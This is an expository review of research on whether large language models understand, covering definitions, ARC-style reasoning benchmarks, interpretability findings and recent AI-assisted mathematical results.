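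This explains why people talk as they do about chatbots, but it does not resolve Mitchell and Krakauer's practical worry. Anyone who described BERT as understanding arguments would have expected it to handle Niven and Kao's rewritten items, but it did not. The description is useful only if the model keeps behaving as a person who understands would, and someone has to test the model or look inside it to know that in advance. Looking inside a network is easier than looking inside a brain, because researchers can record the activity of every artificial neuron.

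### A definition with a pass mark

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, praise the survey but observe that it offers neither a definition of understanding nor a way to evaluate it. They supply both. An agent always understands something in particular, such as arithmetic, which they define as a set of questions with a probability attached to each. Every answer gets a score between 0 and 1, and a score of 0 marks it as ridiculous. The agent understands the subject if

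average score ≥ PG and probability of a ridiculous answer ≤ RID

where PG is a pass mark such as 0.7 and RID is a very small number. "I don't know" can earn a good score where ignorance is reasonable. The second condition captures a common intuition, that someone who gives nine brilliant answers and one absurd one may not have understood the subject at all.

It is also the expensive condition to check. Leyton-Brown and Shoham limit the rate of ridiculous answers to 0.052%, which gives an agent a 95% chance of answering 100 questions without one. If an agent answers 1,000 random questions without a ridiculous answer, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. After 10,000 such answers the bound falls to 0.03%, which is below the limit. If a person grades each answer for $10, the test costs $100,000, and developers must repeat it whenever they retrain the model.

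Explanations reduce the number of questions examiners need to ask. If half the questions concern multiplication and the agent states the procedure by which it multiplies, examiners can check the procedure and spend all their questions on the other half. This works only if the agent actually uses the procedure every time, which Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge is an optimistic assumption. They therefore accept only explicit procedures, such as program code, and not just any plausible string of words. Krakauer's remark that GPT-4 would invent a physics model on request is a reason to doubt the assumption.

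Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded that the LLMs of 2024 did not understand any nontrivial subject, though most could name the capitals of countries. Their definition can be applied to any model. Under it, the answer to Mitchell and Krakauer's last question is yes, because correlations that met both conditions would be understanding. Its weakness is that it depends on the choice of questions. A large random sample cannot expose a shortcut that works throughout the set. BERT, for example, scored 77% on the original argument task, above a pass mark of 70%. Leyton-Brown and Shoham say the set should also include natural rephrasings of a question. This helps, but someone still has to think of the variations that matter.

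### The table and the equation

In *Machine understanding*, Huili Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) decline to pick one definition of understanding. The group, which includes a cognitive scientist, a philosopher, a computer scientist and a psychologist, instead asks what people mean when they say that a system understands something, and distinguishes two main answers. On model-based accounts, understanding consists in what the system has inside, such as a representation of how things depend on each other. On ability-based accounts, it consists in what the system can do. The group thanks Mitchell for her comments.

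They illustrate the difference with two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of observations and answers 83% of a test correctly. EQUATION calculates the distance from d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. It ignores air resistance and scores 76%. An imaginary Dr Benchmark says that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better because it scores higher. Dr Decode prefers EQUATION because its formula captures something about why objects fall as they do. The two doctors agree on every fact about the systems but disagree about whether the score is understanding or only evidence of it.

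The model-based account favours EQUATION, which represents how distance depends on time. An ability-based account seems to favour LOOK-UP, but only if the ability is passing this particular test. For a time of 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP gives no answer unless someone recorded that time. If the examiners added ten questions about times missing from the table to every hundred, and EQUATION got 76% of these right as well, LOOK-UP's score would drop to 75.5%, below EQUATION's 76%. So the ranking on which Dr Benchmark relies depends on which questions the examiners include. If ability means coping with new cases, both accounts favour EQUATION.

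Huili Chen and colleagues describe two further requirements that someone might add to either account. First, a system may need a causal history that connects it in the right way to the thing it understands. LOOK-UP's table might then count in its favour, since its entries came from real falling objects. Second, a system may need to have experienced the thing. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that the girl doesn't know what love is, she means that her daughter has not felt it, not that she cannot define the word.

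These distinctions separate two requirements in Mitchell and Krakauer's case against language models. Their account of concepts requires mental models, which they expect to make possible the abilities they list. The argument about tickling adds a requirement of experience, as does Mitchell's remark to her institute. A system could therefore meet their standard for concepts and still fail the tickle test, and they never say in the paper whether that would matter. It probably would not for driving or diagnosis, but it might for a machine that comforts the bereaved. Huili Chen and colleagues likewise think that history and experience matter more for therapists and companions than for tools.

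LOOK-UP is also a poor stand-in for an LLM. A table fails on every case it doesn't contain, while even the models of 2022 handled many sentences nobody had written before. Most of the dispute is about the possibilities between the table and the equation.

### Degrees and kinds

Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, also cites the paper as a sign of how central the dispute about AI has become, and builds a formal logic in which one agent can have a better understanding than another of why something is true. Understanding comes in numbered levels, from minimal through everyday and scientific understanding to an ideal limit. An explanation ranks lower if it says only that one of several causes was at work, for example that either lightning or arson started a forest fire. For each fact, a higher level of understanding includes all the lower ones. Mitchell and Krakauer's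 zoo of different kinds of understanding has no such order, because one kind need not be an improved version of another.

Keller and Eisenmann, who take their characterization of understanding from Mitchell and Krakauer, also reject a simple yes or no. They describe a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 could work out that the person would expect chocolate, but often gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. The psychologist Tomer Ullman devised this variation and concluded that such models probably had no grasp of other minds. Other researchers later found that many of these errors disappeared when they spelled out what a transparent bag lets people see. Some of the failures therefore came from missing the fact that people can see through the bag, rather than from failing to understand beliefs. A child who gave the same wrong answer would probably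 have a different problem, which is why Mitchell and Krakauer warn against interpreting a model's answers on human tests as if a person had given them.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to the idea that there are many modes of understanding. It argues that LLMs have some kinds of understanding, spread over "a motley mix of mechanisms", but lack the human drive for parsimony. If that is right, the compression that Mitchell and Krakauer admire in Newton is a feature of human understanding but not a requirement for understanding in general.

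## The science of intelligence it called for, and what research has found since

If understanding comes in several kinds, researchers need ways to tell which kind a system has. Mitchell and Krakauer end by asking scientists to build new tests and to stop assuming that a test of human psychology measures the same ability in a machine. They also ask scientists to find out what mechanisms produce a system's answers, work out what each kind of understanding is good and bad at, and learn to combine the different kinds.

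The paper says almost nothing about how to do this. It describes no benchmark or experiment that would meet the request, cites two "promising initial efforts" without saying what they involved, and gives half a sentence to combining the modes. Mitchell and Krakauer also don't say what result would persuade them that a machine had concepts, although one of their three key questions depends on it. Since 2023, Mitchell has spent much of her time on the tests, while other researchers have made most of the progress on mechanisms.

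### Methods from the study of babies and animals

On 4 December 2025 Mitchell gave an invited lecture at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"* (2025) she argued that AI researchers should borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, since they too have to work out what goes on in unfamiliar minds. Her written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, sets out six principles, which she presented again in August 2026 in an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026):

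1. Watch for your own tendency to see human traits in other things. A baby's smile probably means happiness, but a similar expression on a monkey means terror.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments that test other explanations of the behaviour.
3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability is robust and general.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a score.
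5. Distinguish performance, which is what the subject does on the test, from competence, which is the ability the test is meant to measure.
6. Analyse the errors, and welcome results that go against the hypothesis.

Mitchell thinks the second is perhaps the most important. Her example is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. An official study in 1904 declared his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been stopping in response to tiny changes in the questioner's expression. Niven and Kao's experiment on BERT was a similar control.

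Such work can take years. In 2007 psychologists reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 a second group found that the infants might simply have liked how the climber bounced at the top. The first group replied in 2015, and in 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference. Infants changed little over that time, but companies replace AI models within months, so by the time a debate this slow was settled, few people would still be using the models it was about.

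The fifth principle applies in both directions. Infants younger than about nine months don't search for a hidden toy, and Piaget concluded that they didn't know it still existed. Later psychologists suspected that infants did know, but couldn't remember it for long enough or coordinate the reach. A machine may likewise fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. The six principles improve the evidence, but they don't provide a standard for deciding when a system has passed enough controls to be credited with the ability.

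In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), Mitchell explains why tests made for people can mislead. A bar exam, for instance, is designed for candidates who haven't memorized large parts of the internet. She also describes a study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then twice the first number, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is still 190, but all the models tested did substantially worse on problems altered in this way. In people, one skill usually predicts similar skills, so a few tests reveal a good deal. If machine abilities are as uneven as Mitchell says, we can't infer how machines will do on untested tasks from their results on similar ones.

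### The ConceptARC study

Mitchell was on the team that applied these principles in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), first posted as *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* The team used ConceptARC, a simpler relative of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The 480 puzzles cover 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with 30 for each.

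The team tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models saw the grids either as images or as text, with a digit for each colour, and in some runs they could write and execute Python programs. They had to produce the output grid and state the rule in words. The human results came from an earlier study, whose participants saw images. The table shows how often each solver produced exactly the right grid, with the models at medium reasoning effort.

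| Solver | Text | Text with Python | Images | Images with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73% | not tested |

On text, o3 did slightly better than people. The team then read the rules and sorted them into three classes. Intended rules captured the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind, unintended rules fitted the examples in some other way, and incorrect rules didn't fit them. One puzzle's intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the arbitrary digit that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This fitted the examples but gave the wrong grid.

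When the models, given text input and Python, got the grid right, o3 stated the intended rule 72.7% of the time, Gemini 72.4% and Claude 80.3%. People did so 91.1% of the time, but that figure excludes the 18.8% of their correct answers for which the team could not classify a rule. Counting those as failures would lower it to 74.0%, about level with o3 and below Claude. Some of the unclear rules were probably right, but the true gap between people and models could be much smaller than reported.

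People also saw colours instead of digits, so they could not have used the digits' order. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested people on the digits. Their main point is that high scores on the text version don't prove that models use humanlike abstractions, which doesn't depend on that comparison. The rules are good evidence for this point.

With images, by contrast, the accuracy scores understated how often the models found the intended rule. Using Python, o3 stated the rule for 40.0% of items but produced the right grid for only 29.2%, while Gemini's figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could grasp the rule and still get the answer wrong. Python helped o3 by letting it run standard image-processing programs. This is a small example of the combination Mitchell and Krakauer asked for, in which a statistical model uses an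 exact procedure for part of the task.

A stated rule is still only indirect evidence of how a model found its answer. The grids matched the rules in over 90% of the cases the team examined, but a model could have arrived at the grid first and then stated a rule to describe it. The rules also varied between runs. When the team ran 48 items three times, each model gave a rule of the same class all three times for only about 55% of the items.

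These models date from 2025. In September 2026 Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 public ARC puzzles. The models got 63 to 89% of the output grids right. The researchers then asked them to use each rule in five other ways:

- write a program that carries it out
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it
- invent a fresh example
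- repair a faulty example
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

Only 21 to 58% of puzzles survived all five. On 50 new, unpublished puzzles the figure was 1 to 8%.

Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A solver that passed each of five unrelated tests 85% of the time would pass all five only 44% of the time. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning effort. The 1 to 8% cannot show that people would do better, because nobody gave people the five tasks. The researchers kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three team members could produce the right output grid. The study does show that a model can write a correct program for a rule and then break the rule in another task, an error that a person who had written the program would be expected to notice.

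### Three kinds of understanding inside a network

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz draw on mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers work out a trained network's computations by examining its internal parts. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections and distinguish three kinds of understanding.

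The first is conceptual understanding, which connects the many appearances of one thing. At each layer, a network's state is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space. Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The arrow pointed in that direction for images of the bridge and for descriptions of it in different languages, and it did so most strongly only for that bridge. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". This shows that the feature affects what the model writes and isn't merely correlated with it.

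The second kind, state-of-the-world understanding, connects features into facts. For example, weights in some layers turn the Golden Gate Bridge feature into others, such as "in San Francisco" and "opened in 1937". This understanding can also be dynamic, as when the model tracks a changing situation.

The third is principled understanding, in which one rule replaces many separate facts. The evidence comes from "grokking", where a network seems only to memorize its training examples for a long time and then suddenly starts to answer new ones correctly. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a small network that had learned to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. A table of all the sums would need 12,769 entries. The network instead turned the numbers into angles and combined them using formulas from trigonometry, such as

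cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

This is close to the compression that Mitchell and Krakauer admire in Newton, but the network was tiny and only did addition. The result shows that training can produce such a rule, but it gives little evidence about how often large language models have one.

The bridge feature also falls short of a concept in Mitchell and Krakauer's sense, which includes causal knowledge. Someone with the concept of a suspension bridge knows what would happen if the cables snapped, but a feature that detects the bridge and retrieves its opening date need not encode that. Beckmann and Queloz accept that some answers rest on memorized text or shallow rules of thumb rather than the higher kinds of understanding, so the useful question is which mechanism handles a particular task. They also note that researchers disagree about how reliably the standard tool for finding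 features identifies the ones a network actually uses.

### More from less, and a network that plays Othello

Mitchell and Krakauer have since argued for a stricter use of the word "emergence" in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), written with the neuroscientist John Krakauer. AI researchers often apply the word to a sudden jump in test scores. On three-digit addition, for example, a model with 13 billion parameters scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Scores alone can't show emergence in the stricter sense, which requires that a system reorganize itself so that a much shorter description predicts what it will do, as engineers can predict the flow of water without following each molecule.

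Krakauer and colleagues also separate emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator is capable, but it can't adapt its method of finding square roots to other problems. Intelligence, for them, means solving many problems with few ideas and little effort, or "less is more". For example, physicists took the inverse square law from gravity and applied it by analogy to electric charge and sound. They conclude that LLMs show emergent capability at best, and that nobody has yet demonstrated emergent intelligence in them.

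The 2023 paper treated efficiency only as a feature of the human mode of understanding, but it is now part of the definition of intelligence. Under that definition, a system that solved every problem people can solve, but did so wastefully, would not count as intelligent.

Researchers trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. It learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers could tell from its internal state which squares were occupied and by which player. Many took this as evidence of a world model. A later study claimed that the network works out the board with a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that each cover a few situations. One rule might be that a move on a certain square usually flips the piece beside it.

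The two descriptions are compatible. "World model" describes what the network computes, and "bag of heuristics" describes how it computes it. For Beckmann and Queloz, crude mechanisms can exist alongside understanding, so the heuristics need not count against it. For Krakauer and colleagues, the heuristics matter a great deal, because emergence requires a compact model and a sprawling collection of rules isn't one. They also say there was only weak evidence that the network used its internal board to choose moves, although they had called the same representation "causally relevant" a few lines earlier. The researchers who trained the network had altered the internal board and found that the predicted moves changed to match. So the network seems to have a world model, in the sense of a representation that preserves the structure of the game and affects what the network does. Whether that amounts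 to understanding depends on whether understanding has to be economical, which more experiments on Othello won't decide.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested models' behaviour and examined their internal workings. They generated 1,600 new puzzles on the ConceptARC concepts, with ten test grids each instead of three. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have solved all ten in about 1%. It therefore seems to have had a reliable rule for some puzzles and something less reliable for many others.

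Mondorf and colleagues then compared the model's internal states after it had read the examples. In 73% of comparisons, against 50% expected by chance, the states for two puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, were closer together than those for two puzzles that called for different operations. For puzzles that shared a ConceptARC concept, such as "inside and outside", the figure was 64.5%. Matching the puzzles for visual similarity barely changed the result for operations. So the model groups puzzles by something more abstract than their appearance, but its categories differ from those of the benchmark's designers. This is probably the most direct evidence so far for a different mode of understanding, though the study has not shown that the model relies on these groupings when it answers.

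### The forecast

Mitchell and Krakauer's paper closes by predicting that LLMs will remain better suited to problems that need enormous amounts of recorded knowledge and where performance matters most, while people will be better suited to problems "for which we have limited knowledge and strong causal mechanisms". In March 2026 Mitchell still held a view similar to the second part of this prediction. She told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that dealing with novelty takes world models and analogy, and that she did not think LLMs yet had that capacity.

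Two mathematical results soon tested this. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026).

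The second result concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomial maps, meaning maps that use polynomial formulas to turn one list of numbers into another. The conjecture is that if a certain determinant built from the map's derivatives is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can undo the first. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. One can check a counterexample by computing the determinant and finding two inputs that give the same output. Terence Tao (July 2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that this one is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

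How these results bear on the forecast depends on what "limited knowledge" means. It could mean that nobody knows the answer, in which case people should have the advantage on unsolved problems that demand strict reasoning from a few principles. The two results are strong evidence against the forecast on that reading. Mathematicians had not disproved Erdős's conjecture in 80 years. Tao's remark is also evidence against a suggestion by Krakauer and colleagues that LLMs may prove most useful on problems that require brute force.

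"Limited knowledge" could also mean little recorded material to learn from. Mathematics has an immense literature, so on this reading it is a knowledge-heavy problem, and the forecast could still be right. The puzzle studies give the forecast some support. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch, and it fully solved 2% of the puzzles with three examples of each and 58% with 24. But that network was not a language model, and *PotARCin* had no proper human comparison for its new puzzles. Mathematics also has proofs rather than causes, so neither result tests the part of the forecast about causal mechanisms.

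The second reading is also easy to defend against counterexamples, because after a model succeeds in a field, anyone can decide that the field must have been rich in recorded knowledge. For a fair test, researchers would have to choose the problem in advance. They could build an unfamiliar machine, introduce a fault, and give people and models the same short manual and the same chances to intervene. If the forecast is right, people should find the fault in fewer tries than models.
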